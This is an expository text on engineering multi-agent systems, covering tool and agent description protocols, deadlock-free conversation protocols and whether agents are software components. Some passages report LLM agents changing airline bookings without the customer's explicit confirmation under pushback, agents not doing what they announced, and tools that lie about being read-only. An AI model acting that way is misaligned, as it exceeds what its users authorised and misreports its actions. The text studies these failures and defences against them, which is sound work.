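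The evaluation began with a four-day workshop in which the main stakeholders described concrete scenarios and ranked them by importance. Later, an outside team and the stakeholders spent a day applying the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), a structured review of how well a design handles such scenarios. They focused on flexibility, openness, performance and robustness. One important result was a clearer view of the trade-off between flexibility and wireless network use, since vehicles that keep reconsidering their choices need up-to-date information.

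The team also tested performance in a simulation with 14 vehicles and 45 loads, where all the loads appeared at the start. In their method, each load attracts idle vehicles through a signal that spreads through the virtual environment, and vehicles repel one another so that they don't all head for the same load. A static method, which immediately assigned each load to the best vehicle at that moment, took about 2.5 times as long to deliver all the loads.

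The result is weaker evidence for decentralised control than it may seem. Much of the gain may come from postponing each assignment until a vehicle starts the job, which a central server could also do. The test also suits late decisions, because with 45 loads and 14 vehicles most loads have to wait. Weyns and colleagues tested the software on real vehicles as well, but the 2.5 figure comes from this one stress test.

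Moving control from a central server to agents had drawbacks. The control software took more than eight person-years and came to about 100,000 lines of code. The central server had been predictable and had made errors easier to diagnose. Egemin had a team of engineers who wrote the rules for each warehouse layout, but negotiation between agents, one of the new ways of assigning loads, required quite different skills. Weyns (2010), in *Architecture-Based Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, sums up the experience by calling the development of such systems "95% software engineering and 5% multi-agent systems theory".

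A review such as ATAM can identify a trade-off, but finding out how large it is often requires measurement. *Design choices for agent-based control of AGVs in the dough making process* (Mes, van der Heijden and van Hillegersberg, 2008) compares agent designs for vehicles in an industrial bakery. The researchers found that qualitative design guidelines were not enough to select the best design, so they also simulated the alternatives with data from the bakery.

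### Tools described to a language model

LLM agents need something like the MAS-CF catalogue, because an agent has to find out at run time which services exist. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting language model applications to outside tools. A server offers tools, and a client inside the application requests a list of them. The application passes the list to the model, which selects a tool and supplies the arguments. The client then sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

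The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its section on tool definitions, *Tools* (2026), says that each tool has a name, a description in words and an input schema, which formally defines the tool's arguments, their types and which are required. The tool's author can add an output schema, in which case servers must return results that fit it and clients should check that they do. Input schemas are a clear advance on the untyped lists of MAS-CF, since a program can use them to reject a call with a missing argument or text in place of a number. Authors can also combine conditions in a schema, for instance to require either a postcode or a pair of coordinates.

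The specification's weather examples show the limits of type checking. One tool returns the temperature as a number and gives the unit only in the field's description, "Temperature in celsius". Another returns a sentence giving the temperature in New York as 72°F. If the first tool also returned 72, the result would pass every check against the schema, but a model that trusted the description would report 72°C, which is higher than any temperature recorded in a city. The schema also doesn't connect the result to the request, so a tool asked for the temperature in New York could return Boston's and still pass.

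Some important conditions appear only in a tool's description. The July version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, in which a server kept information about a client between calls. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it, according to the project's release announcement. Operators can therefore replace one copy with another between calls. If a tool has to keep data, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. The specification recommends that the tool's description state how long the basket lasts, for example that it expires after 24 hours without activity. The protocol has no field for this.

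In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's author can indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it interacts with the outside world. A March 2026 post on the protocol's blog explains that these are only hints, since a server can label a tool as read-only "and delete your files anyway". Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. A tool without hints gets worst-case defaults, so a careful client would ask the user before running it. The post recommends network controls or an isolated environment when a guarantee is needed.

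Leaving so much to prose helps when the caller is a language model. If the model asks for a flight on a past date, the server can reply with today's date and an explanation that the departure date must be in the future. The model can then correct the argument and try again. An agent in MAS-CF could recover this way only if its developer had foreseen the error.

The list of tools can change while the system runs. Servers can notify clients of a change, and each list comes with a limit on how long clients may keep it (five minutes in the specification's example). A client may therefore offer the model a tool that the server has already changed. Tool names can also clash, because they only need to be unique within one server. If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the client should distinguish them, for instance by adding a prefix.

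### Agents described to other agents

The Model Context Protocol mainly connects agents to tools, while Agent2Agent, which Google launched in 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that other programs can find at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include the agent's name, description and version, the addresses and transport methods it supports, the media types it accepts and returns, and its skills. Agents don't share their plans or tools, so a caller can rely only on the card and the messages.

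Each skill on the card has an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and may have examples, but it has no list of typed arguments. In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, the only skill has the description "Say hi.", the example "hi" and text as its input. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". A media type can specify that a result will be text or an image, but not which facts it will contain.

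| Part of the interface | What a program can check | What only prose describes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | Names, types, which are required, and any limits the author adds | What they mean and when to use the tool |
| Tool results | Structure, if there is an output schema | Units, accuracy and connection to the request |
| Tool side effects | Nothing from the definition alone, since the hints may be false | Conditions such as how long stored data lasts |
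| Connection to an agent | Address, transport method, protocol version and security requirements | Little |
| Agent skills | Identifiers and media types | What the agent can do, what information it needs and how well it performs |

Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent strengthened the parts that programs can check. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, clients can verify a digital signature on a card, and the card lists a protocol version for each address. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the issuer may still have exaggerated the agent's abilities. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* explains that the new version also rearranged the card, which had been relatively flat in version 0.3, and that this broke compatibility with older clients. A standard for describing components is itself an interface, so changing it can disconnect components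 that haven't changed.

### Choosing a provider by reading

In MAS-CF, a controller finds a provider by matching the exact name of the service. In many LLM systems, an orchestrating agent chooses the providers. It divides a task into parts, uses the other agents' descriptions to choose one for each part, writes instructions for the chosen agents and combines their results. The other agents may be presented to it as tools or through their cards.

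An orchestrator can use services whose names its developer never knew. If one agent offers "course planning" and another "degree advice", a language model can infer that either might help a student choose modules, whereas the MAS-CF controller would search for "Advising Receive" and find neither. But the model may choose wrongly, and its choice may differ from one run to the next. Rewording a description can redirect work to another agent without any change to the programs, and an agent whose provider overstates its abilities may be given work it cannot do.

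The instructions are usually prose as well, so at each handover the orchestrator may leave out something the other agent needs, or the other agent may misinterpret what it receives. Developers can reduce this risk by moving conditions out of the prose. For example, if the orchestrator has to pass a student number and a year as separate, typed arguments, a program can detect when it leaves out the year, although it can still pass the wrong one.

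Under the protocol, an agent in such a system is easy to replace. An operator can put a new language model behind the same card, at the same address, and every caller will still find an agent that accepts and returns text. The card includes a version number for the agent, but the operator decides when to change it, and the number does not indicate how well the new model does the work. Callers who depend on the agent have to test that themselves.

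## Rules for conversations between agents

The interfaces of MAS-CF, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent describe individual messages but not their order, so two agents can each accept every message the other might send and still wait for each other forever.

### Two agents that never start

Suppose the Advisor from the academic system works with a second agent, the Registrar, which books places on courses. The Advisor's developer wants every plan to be realistic, so the Advisor sends a plan only once it has a booking. The Registrar's developer wants to avoid wasted bookings, so the Registrar makes a booking only once it has a plan. Neither agent ever sends anything, even though the types match because the Registrar accepts plans and the Advisor accepts bookings.

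A deadlock is a state in which every agent in a group waits for another agent in the group, so none of them can continue. For example, two agents deadlock if each waits for the other to go first. Each agent works correctly with a partner that goes first, so a developer who tests each one with such a partner finds no fault. A time limit would end the wait, but if both agents then restart in the same way, they get stuck again.

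A conversation protocol removes the deadlock by fixing which agent sends which message, and when. The Advisor could send a draft plan first. The Registrar would either reply with a booking or report that a course is full, and the Advisor would then settle the final plan. The Registrar still waits for the Advisor, but the Advisor can now start without waiting for anyone.

Agents built on language models also get stuck. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five models with the dining philosophers, Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, the deadlock rate ranged from 25 per cent of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared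 with 13 per cent for agents that chose their actions at random. These rates include temporary jams, because the test counted a deadlock whenever every agent held one fork, even though an agent could still put its fork down.

The same Gemini model did much better under other rules. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, and saw no deadlock in 20 runs. Three rounds of messages before each move had the same effect, but a single round barely helped, with a deadlock rate of 87 per cent.

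### Standard patterns and written clauses

FIPA, the body whose message standards JADE follows, published reusable conversation patterns called interaction protocols. In the Request protocol, which FIPA (2002) made a standard, an initiator asks a participant to perform an action. The participant refuses or agrees, though it may skip the agreement if the action is quick. Unless it refuses, it must then report a failure, completion or a result. Every message carries an identifier for the conversation, so that an agent in several conversations can tell them apart.

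This pattern would prevent the deadlock, provided that the developers make the Advisor the initiator. If both agents take the participant's role, both wait again. The rule for cancelling has a subtler gap. The initiator can send a cancel message at any point, with the same conversation identifier, and the participant replies "done" if the cancellation succeeds. If the Advisor cancels a booking while the Registrar's "done" for that booking is still on its way, the Advisor receives a "done" with the right identifier and must read the content to learn whether it confirms the booking or the cancellation. FIPA lists asynchrony and the effects of cancelling among the issues the standard does not address. It also drew its protocols as diagrams without a formal meaning, so nobody can prove from the diagram alone that a conversation never gets stuck.

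The best-known pattern for larger groups is the contract net, which Smith (1980) developed in *The Contract Net Protocol* for computers that share out the parts of a problem. In the FIPA version, summarised in San José State University's *FIPA Interaction Protocols*, an initiator broadcasts a call for proposals and accepts or rejects the proposals it receives. The chosen agent later reports that the task is complete. The initiator needs a deadline for replies because a responder may never answer. Other protocols govern bargaining. Under the monotonic concession protocol, for example, a negotiator cannot take back a concession.

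David Robertson's Lightweight Coordination Calculus (LCC) replaces the diagrams with short programs. A protocol in LCC has one clause for each role, and the clauses for the example could look like this:

```
a(advisor, A) ::
    plan(P) => a(registrar, R) then
    ( booking(B) <= a(registrar, R) or full(P) <= a(registrar, R) )

a(registrar, R) ::
    plan(P) <= a(advisor, A) then
    ( booking(B) => a(advisor, A) <- reserve(P, B)
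      or full(P) => a(advisor, A) <- no_places(P) )
```

The symbol `=>` marks a message sent to a role, and `<=` marks one received. The single arrow introduces a condition the agent must satisfy before it may send. The protocol fixes the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so the Registrar decides in its own way whether a course has places. An agent does not have to know the protocol beforehand, because the sender can attach it to the message. The recipient then looks up the clause for its role and continues from there.

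In *Lightweight coordination calculus for agent systems*, Robertson recalls presenting LCC in 2004 as a way to specify social norms, the behaviour a group requires of its members, when there was little experience of using it. The designer still has to make the clauses fit together. If the Advisor's clause began by receiving the booking, it would be valid LCC, but the two agents would deadlock as before.

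### One description, one program per agent

Designers usually think of a conversation as a whole, while each agent runs its own program. Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* that this difference can cause problems. Projection deals with it by deriving each agent's program from a single global description that the designer writes.

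Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, do this for LLM agents. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram from telecommunications, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Their language expresses such charts as text, with choices and loops added. The example becomes:

```
msg Advisor(plan) -> Registrar(plan)
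act Registrar: free = check_places(plan)
if free @ Registrar then
    act Registrar: booking = reserve(plan)
    msg Registrar(booking) -> Advisor(booking)
else
    act Advisor: plan = replan(plan)
```

`msg` marks a message, `act` marks work that one agent does alone, and `@ Registrar` means that only the Registrar makes the choice. The projection goes through the text line by line. It turns each message into a send in the sender's program and a receive in the receiver's, and puts work in the program of the agent that does it. For a choice, the deciding agent sends its decision to every other agent that has a part in either branch.

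| Global description | Advisor's program | Registrar's program |
|---|---|---|
| The Advisor sends the plan | Send the plan | Receive the plan |
| The Registrar checks for places | Nothing | Check for places |
| The Registrar chooses a branch | Receive the decision | Send the decision |
| If there are places | Receive the booking | Reserve places and send the booking |
| If there are none | Replan | Nothing |

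The designer did not write the message in the third row. Without it, the Registrar would send nothing when a course was full, and the Advisor would wait indefinitely for a booking.

Multiparty session types, an older approach from programming language theory, also start from a global description and project it onto each role. A type checker can then compare each agent's program with its part. *Less is More Revisited* (2024) proves that agents whose types correspond to a global type satisfy safety, deadlock-freedom and liveness. It also defines projection as a partial function, so some descriptions have no projection. For example, a third agent might have to email the student only after a successful booking, without being told whether the booking succeeded. *Multiparty Session Types for Safe Runtime Adaptation in an Actor Language* (2021) excludes such cases with a condition called role enabling,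 which requires each role to receive a message after a choice before it communicates further. The designer has to add the missing message by hand. In the language of Bollig and colleagues, projection adds it and always succeeds, which matters when a language model writes the description.

### What the proof covers

Bollig and colleagues prove two results about every well-typed workflow, in which each message carries values of the types its receiver expects. First, the global description and the local programs allow the same complete runs, apart from the added decision messages. Second, the local programs cannot deadlock, because from any point they reach, they can all still finish. The researchers checked both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs cover the language and its projection rules, but not ZipperGen, the separate Python software that follows those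 rules to run the workflows.

The guarantee holds only if messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent, every loop ends, and every action returns. A call to a language model that hangs can therefore still leave the other agents waiting, and Bollig and colleagues leave time limits for such calls to future work. Crashes are another problem, and *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2023) extends session types to cover them. The proof shows that a way to finish always exists, but a badly written scheduler could still fail to give some agent its turn.

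In the workflow, each model call, tool call and human decision is a closed box with typed inputs and outputs. Bollig and colleagues illustrate this with two language models that judge whether a patient's notes support a diagnosis such as sepsis. Each model forms a first verdict without seeing the other's. The models then exchange verdicts and reasons and reconsider until they agree. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, the answer is "unknown". The exchange cannot deadlock, but the diagnosis may be wrong, for example when both models make the same mistake and so agree at once.

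A workflow can run to the end and still give the wrong answer, as a small experiment by Bollig and colleagues shows. They asked six models to write a workflow that divides a calculation among three calculator agents. The expression was (2−4)×(2+3) + 3/(3−x), with x equal to 2 or 3, and the answer had to be 0 whenever the division was by zero. ZipperGen accepted all ten of GPT-4.1's workflows at the first attempt, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the fraction to zero and returned −10. Three smaller models produced no acceptable workflow in eight attempts per run. Every accepted workflow ran to the end, including the wrong ones, but ten runs per model are too few to show much about how the models compare.

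### Keeping a model to its part

ZipperGen's generated code sends the messages and calls a model only inside an action, so the model cannot send a message out of turn. Many LLM agents instead choose their own next step from a list of tools, and developers put the protocol in the instructions, which the model may ignore. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces the protocol with software outside the model. The developer defines a set of states and the tools allowed in each. At every turn, the software offers the model only the allowed tools and blocks any other call before it takes effect. It also rejects any protocol that contains a state from which no final state can be reached.

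The test used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi instructed the customers to push back when first asked to confirm ("just do it and stop asking") and to say yes only if asked again. An ordinary agent broke the rule in 13 of the 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent under Concordat never broke it, and its success rate did not differ significantly from the ordinary agent's. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule, so a test without pressure would not have revealed the problem. In the first Haiku run, the benchmark also gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unauthorised change, because the booking ended up as expected.

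Concordat's perfect record follows from its design, because it uses the same test as the evaluation to decide whether a customer has said yes. The test looks for a keyword, so a reply like "yes, but not that one" would pass. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

Fixed sequences can be too rigid for some conversations. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026) lets the designer declare which agent has priority in setting each piece of information and which actions conflict, and it provides procedures for checking the resulting protocol's safety and liveness. *Strabo* (2026) describes Peach, a programming model for Langshaw in which an adapter tracks the conversation and lists the actions that an agent may currently take.

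### Roles with required documents

Lighter rules may help even without a proof. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents SEMAP, a method built on top of Agent2Agent for teams of agents that write and check software. Each role has a contract listing the artifacts it requires and those it must produce, such as code from the Coder and a review log from the Reviewer. Messages carry labelled objects, so a receiver can tell code from a comment. A state machine moves the task through stages such as implementing and reviewing, and the result of a check determines the next stage.

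The evaluation compared SEMAP with teams built in MetaGPT, an existing framework. On programming tasks, the teams consisted of a chief executive, a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, and worked for up to five rounds. On security tasks, three agents examined a piece of code once and voted on whether it was vulnerable. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the failures as unclear specification, misalignment between agents or poor verification.

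| Task | Model | Failures with MetaGPT | Failures with SEMAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | GPT-4.1-nano | 256 | 92 | 64% |
| Single functions | DeepSeek-V3 | 112 | 34 | 70% |
| Whole programs | GPT-4.1-nano | 103 | 90 | 13% |
| Whole programs | DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 29 | 57% |
| Vulnerabilities in C/C++ | GPT-4.1-nano | 78 | 56 | 28% |
| Vulnerabilities in C/C++ | DeepSeek-V3 | 48 | 44 | 8% |
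| Vulnerabilities in Python | GPT-4.1-nano | 38 | 20 | 47% |
| Vulnerabilities in Python | DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 46 | 16% |

Failures fell in all eight comparisons, but mostly in categories other than misalignment between agents. In the first row, SEMAP had 164 fewer failures, of which 98 concerned unclear specification, 44 verification and only 22 misalignment. The measure counts failures that a model noticed in the teams' work, and a team can make fewer of them and still deliver a faulty program. Mao and colleagues did not test the contracts, messages and stages separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

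Such contracts also don't rule out deadlock. If the Coder's contract required a review log and the Reviewer's required code, neither agent could start. Mao and colleagues plan to add formal checks of the protocol, which would detect this kind of deadlock.

### Valid messages with false content

The Registrar can follow every step of its projected program and still send a booking for the wrong term, or report one that it never made. The conversation still ends properly and the deadlock proof still holds. With language models, errors can also build up gradually. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes messages that drift in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. A student's request for "statistics, ideally this year" might reach the Registrar as "statistics this year".

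An agent may also announce one thing and do another. When the Gemini agents in the fork experiment had three rounds to announce their moves, they did what they announced only 76 per cent of the time, according to Hasan and BusiReddyGari. That was enough to avoid deadlock in the experiment, but a protocol that relied on every announcement would fail often.

In negotiations, an agent may have a reason to mislead the other side. Agent2Agent lets agents for competing parties negotiate, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) observes that the standard does not cover whether their offers are strategically sound. It cites earlier experiments in which language models often accepted offers that were clearly worse than an alternative.

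A designer can add steps that check the content of messages. For example, the Advisor could look up each booking in the university's records before settling the plan, and the projection would keep this check in the right order. Such a check works only if the agent has a second source. In the cylinder example, only B can see the object from the side, so A has nothing to compare B's answer with.

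## Whether an agent is a kind of software component

Software engineers disagree about whether an agent is a component with a few extra properties or a different kind of unit. The answer affects how far methods for checking components apply to agents. For example, when the Advisor sends a plan, the Registrar may reply that the course is full. A developer could also write the Registrar as an ordinary booking component whose `reserve` function runs whenever another program calls it, and the Advisor might not detect the difference.

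### Szyperski's component and Jennings's agent

The best-known definition of a component comes from a 1996 workshop. Szyperski (2002), in *What a component is and is not*, explains that a component has contracts for its interfaces and declares everything it needs from its surroundings. People who have never seen its code can install it and combine it with other components. Its developer and its users work "in mutual ignorance", so they share only the contract.

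Szyperski also rules out observable state, so nobody should be able to tell two copies of a component apart. A payroll database program can be a component, but not when combined with one company's payroll data, because then no two installations would behave alike. A running agent is not a component under this rule, since two copies of the Advisor that have dealt with different students will give different answers. The Advisor's program can be a component before it has dealt with any students.

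Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, uses Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent as an "encapsulated computer system" that is in some environment and can act flexibly and autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Encapsulation gives an agent clear boundaries and interfaces, but components have these too, so Jennings distinguishes agents by their autonomy. An object, in the programming sense of data bundled with the functions that work on it, controls its data but not when its functions run. Jennings calls objects "totally obedient to one another" because a public function runs whenever another object calls it.

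That argument is about objects. Jennings says much less about components, mainly that existing methods fix the interactions between parts too rigidly. But Kozaczynski, of the software company Rational, quotes another workshop definition, in which other programs can discover a component's interfaces and connect to it at run time. Rigid connections are common in component-based systems, but a component doesn't have to have them.

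### The case for a single kind of unit

Szyperski's definition allows a component to have its own thread of control and to refuse requests. A `reserve` function refuses a request when it returns "full", and its contract can list the circumstances in which it will do so. Jennings also describes wrapping an old program in code that translates agents' requests into calls on it, so that other agents can deal with it as they would with any agent. If such a wrapper is enough to make a program an agent, an agent's partners cannot tell from its interface whether it makes decisions, and a component's users are supposed to rely only on its interface.

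Briot (2024), in *From Procedures, Objects, Actors, Components, Services, to Agents*, uses the history of programming to argue that agents continue the development of earlier software units. Over time, programming languages have postponed the choice of which code to run. In early Fortran, a jump to a numbered line fixed that choice in advance. In Smalltalk, the choice depends on the class of the object that receives the message, which may be known only at run time. An agent's choice also depends on its goals and circumstances. Connections have become more flexible too. An object holds its references to other objects in its own code, while a designer can connect a component to a second receiver without editing the component. An agent can address a role, such as "midfielder" in a robot football team, and reach whichever agents are playing it.

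On this view, agents have gone further in the same direction as components. ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001) makes a similar point about objects. A programmer can write object-oriented code in C, but object-oriented languages offer another way of thinking about a system, and so do agents.

### The case for a different unit

A component's contract specifies what the caller will get if the inputs are right. Jennings points out that an agent may carry out a request, refuse it or change it through negotiation, and that in general nobody can know in advance which will happen. An agent's contract can therefore guarantee a result only if the agent agrees to the request. *Emerging trends in computing*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, says that nobody can invoke an agent directly as they would an object, though its owner can assign it tasks. It also calls agents "autonomous,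 communicative components", so an agent can still count as a component despite this difference.

Autonomy makes an agent harder to reason about mainly when its contract doesn't cover its reasons for refusing. If the contract lets the Registrar refuse only when a course is full, the Advisor's developer can plan for both answers, and the Registrar is as easy to reason about as a component with two possible outcomes. If the Registrar also holds back places for final-year students, or for whichever department it expects to need them, and the contract leaves this out, the developer would have to know the Registrar's goals to predict its answer.

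Jennings accepts that the pattern and outcome of agents' interactions are unpredictable, and that the behaviour of the whole system can be very hard to predict from its parts. Designers can reduce the problem with protocols they can analyse, fixed organisational structures or limits on who interacts with whom. In effect, these measures make agents more predictable by making them more like components. Jennings notes that they also limit what the approach can do.

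### Building one from the other

Jennings did not expect agents to replace components. Agents describe a system at a higher level, and developers can use components to implement them. Noël (2012), in *Component-based Software Architectures and Multi-Agent Systems*, divides the work into macro-level design, which splits the problem into agents and their interactions, and micro-level design, which determines what each agent needs inside to play its part and connects the design to the code.

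Noël, Arcangeli and Gleizes, in *Component-Based Agent Architectures to Build Dedicated Agent Frameworks*, illustrate the gap with simulated ants that coordinate by leaving scent trails. In JADE, the programmer has to imitate scent with messages. The simulation tool NetLogo makes scent easy to simulate but has no advanced way for ants to message one another. Their tool, MAY, lets developers assemble the kind of agent they need from components. In one example, a life-cycle component needs an operation that fetches the next message, and a behaviour component needs one that sends messages. The editor reports both as missing until the developer adds a message component that provides them. MAY checks that exactly one component supplies every required operation, but it relies on an operation's name and types to indicate its meaning. If the student number and year were both plain numbers, it would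 miss the same mix-up as MAS-CF.

Agents can also help build systems out of components. Briot's 2005 slides describe COGENTS, a project on software for designing and simulating petrochemical plants. An earlier project had standardised the interfaces of components that simulate parts of a plant, and COGENTS added matchmaking techniques to find components that fit together. In Noël's thesis, agents assemble and adapt component architectures themselves, but the thesis describes this part of the work as exploratory.

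### The two units compared

| | Component | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Typed interfaces, with connections drawn outside the component | Messages to a named agent or a role, using a shared vocabulary and protocol |
| Control | Usually runs when called | Decides whether and when to act |
| Binding time | Design, assembly or run time | Usually run time, sometimes for each request |
| Reuse | The code behind an interface | Also whole agents and patterns of conversation, such as the contract net |
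| Substitution | The new part must meet the old contract | The new agent must also fit the role and take over any unfinished commitments |
| Testing | Compare outputs with the contract | Also vary the agent's goals, knowledge and partners |

The rows on substitution and testing matter most for reliability. Briot asks in his slides how a designer can tell whether an agent can fill a role. Before the agent runs, a designer can check its function signatures and contracts, and whether the role is compatible with its existing roles. To check the rest, the designer needs integration tests and monitoring while the system runs.

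Jennings illustrates the difference with a factory that builds cars to individual orders. Its machines process parts, and some join parts together. The standard solution is a central schedule, typically for one day, that sets when each part leaves the store and which machines it visits. In a component-based design, a scheduler would provide this schedule and the machines' controllers would follow it. When a machine breaks down, the factory must either recalculate the schedule, which takes a lot of computation, or continue with an outdated one.

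In the agent-based solution, every part and machine has an agent. A part's agent tries to get its part to the end of the line with all required operations done, and a machine's agent tries to keep its machine productive by choosing which parts to accept. If a part is late for a joining operation, its agent tells the agents of the other parts and they agree on a new time. Once the parts are joined, their agents negotiate with the agents of later machines as a single unit. If a machine ruins one of the parts, the agents of the others look for a replacement.

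An engineer can test the scheduler by giving it a list of orders and checking the timetable. Testing the agents means running the whole factory, or a simulation of it, with many different delays and breakdowns. But a new machine can join the agents' negotiations without anyone rewriting a central program. Jennings credits deployed systems of this kind with higher throughput and greater robustness, but gives no figures. As with Egemin's vehicles, some of the gain may come from deciding late, which a central scheduler could also do if recalculating took little computation.

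### A search engine built twice

The clearest measurement of a hybrid comes from HOTAIR, a search engine at University College Dublin. Three teams of agents prepare documents for searching. Gatherers download them, translators convert them to a common format and indexers add them to the index. An agent with finished documents broadcasts how many are waiting, and agents in the next team normally go to the longest queue. A performance manager can override their choices, pause agents or shift resources between teams. In the original version, agents communicated only in FIPA's message language, so they had to compose and parse formal messages even to fetch the next batch of documents.

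In *An Agent-Based Approach to Component Management* (2009), Lillis, Collier and colleagues rebuilt the system with a framework called SoSAA. The agents still decide where to get documents, but components do the fetching and processing. An agent loads its components, connects them and watches for the events they report. On a single machine, a translator's component collects documents by calling a function on the gatherer's queue. Between machines, a pair of adaptor components sends the documents over a network connection.

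On one machine, the new version took 44 per cent of the old version's time. Its smallest gain came on two machines, where it took 54 per cent. Each figure is an average of three runs. The description of the set-up gives 3,000 documents per run, but the results give 5,000. Adding the second machine slightly slowed the new version, because network connections replaced some of the direct calls. Adding a fourth machine slowed the old version by 5 per cent and the new one by 8 per cent, because the performance manager did not create enough agents to use it.

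The experiment shows that formal messages are an inefficient way to do routine work. It is weaker evidence on how agents compare with components, since agents make the decisions in both versions. Lillis and colleagues argue that components alone could not have done the job because components cannot reason or coordinate. But they did not build a version with only components, and an ordinary program can also pick the longest queue. They also replaced hand-written thread management with the framework's own, which may account for part of the gain. They found the new code easier to read, but did not measure development time or defects.

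### Goals as services

Dragone, who also worked on SoSAA, later objected that running two frameworks makes development more work and the system slower. Dragone's Self-OSGi (2012) instead builds the belief-desire-intention model into OSGi, a Java standard for components that developers can install, start and replace while a program runs. Self-OSGi represents a goal as a service interface and a plan as a component that provides the service.

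For example, a robot's goal of being at a certain location has two plans, one that steers by laser and one that steers by sonar. When another component requests the goal, it receives a stand-in object that chooses a plan when called. The laser plan first estimates the energy needed and reports an error if the battery is too low, so the framework tries the next plan. If a plan fails halfway, the framework can call another. It also records how often and how fast each plan succeeds, and uses these records in later choices.

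In a simulation where the laser failed during the journey, the robot stopped and then continued by sonar. Recovery took 72 milliseconds on average over ten runs. A similar replacement took 312 milliseconds in an earlier system that paired a component framework with a standard agent toolkit. The extra machinery added 0.15 milliseconds per goal. Dragone says that the real robot hardly benefits from the speed, because its sensors take time to start. The test shows that an ordinary component framework can retry failed goals with little overhead, but it does not show that robots built this way fail less often.

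Self-OSGi partly supports the view that agents and components are one kind of unit. The caller uses a goal like any other function, and the framework chooses how to achieve it. But a plan can decline a request only if the plan is not feasible. No part of the system weighs the request against its own goals, the ability that Jennings regards as distinctive of agents.

### Why industry adopted so little

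Jennings predicted that agents would become a mainstream way of building software, because they continued existing trends in programming and suited open networks such as the Internet. Jennings also quotes a bolder forecast, that agents would be "pervasive in every market by the year 2000". In 2000, Jennings placed agents at the stage where early adopters build systems based on qualitative arguments. Nine years later, Lillis and colleagues still described the use of agents in open distributed systems as limited.

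They blamed the tools and the skills required. Agent toolkits focused on coordinating large groups of reasoning agents and often neglected the application's ordinary functions. Standards covered messages between agents but gave much less help in connecting agents to existing systems. Programming the ordinary functions also took a different background from designing a society of agents, as Egemin had found. Dragone adds that an agent platform forced programmers to organise the whole application around agents, even if they wanted agents for only one part.

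Agents also had simpler competitors. Briot notes that web services, which let programs call one another over the web, were lighter to deploy than some distributed component standards. They offered discovery and some coordination, though less than multi-agent systems did. Component frameworks were also gaining the ability to reconfigure themselves while running, which had been one of the attractions of agents.

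These explanations come from researchers who built agent tools or studied agents, not from surveys of companies that decided against them. Jennings conceded in 2000 that data on cost and defects were lacking, which would have made it harder to persuade a cautious manager to adopt agents. The published measurements of the hybrids cover only running time.

### Component practices for LLM agents

Agents did eventually reach ordinary products, but through language models. The debate has become more practical because developers now have to decide which component engineering practices still work.

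Versioning carries over to agents if the version covers everything that affects behaviour. Szyperski recommends treating a component with different configuration files, such as one adapted to another country, as a different but related component, even if its code is unchanged. By the same logic, an LLM agent with a reworded instruction or a new model is a new component. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, warn that such changes can alter behaviour that developers had accepted. They also describe how Anthropic updated Claude Research, in which a lead agent delegates searches to others. An update could catch agents in the middle of a long task, so the team kept the old and new versions running together and moved traffic across gradually. This method, familiar from component engineering, works because a program can identify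 which version is handling a request, and developers don't need to know in advance how the two will differ.

Other practices work only for some parts of a contract. Briot lists four levels at which contracts can apply to components: types, behaviour, synchronisation and quality of service. For LLM agents, programs can check types with schemas, projected protocols can handle synchronisation, and two aspects of quality of service, response time and cost, are easy to measure. Behaviour is harder, because a program can check a condition such as "the booking exists in the university's records" but not one such as "the plan suits the student". Developers usually write conditions of the second kind in prose, which the model may interpret differently from one run to the next.

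A passed test shows less about an LLM agent than about an ordinary component. If a component has no randomness or hidden state and passes a test once, it will pass that test every time. An LLM agent that fails one run in seven still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 independent runs in a row. Replacing an agent therefore requires running each test many times on both the old and the new version, and even then the results apply only to situations like those tested.

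Selection from a catalogue cannot replace these tests, since agent cards describe the quality of an agent's work only in prose.

Szyperski distinguishes black-box reuse, where developers rely only on the interface and specification, from white-box reuse, where they study the code and come to depend on its details. A new release is likely to break programs that depend on such details. Developers who tune an agent's instructions to one model's behavior run the same risk, although they have never seen inside the model. The context clearing that Anthropic's engineers added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example.

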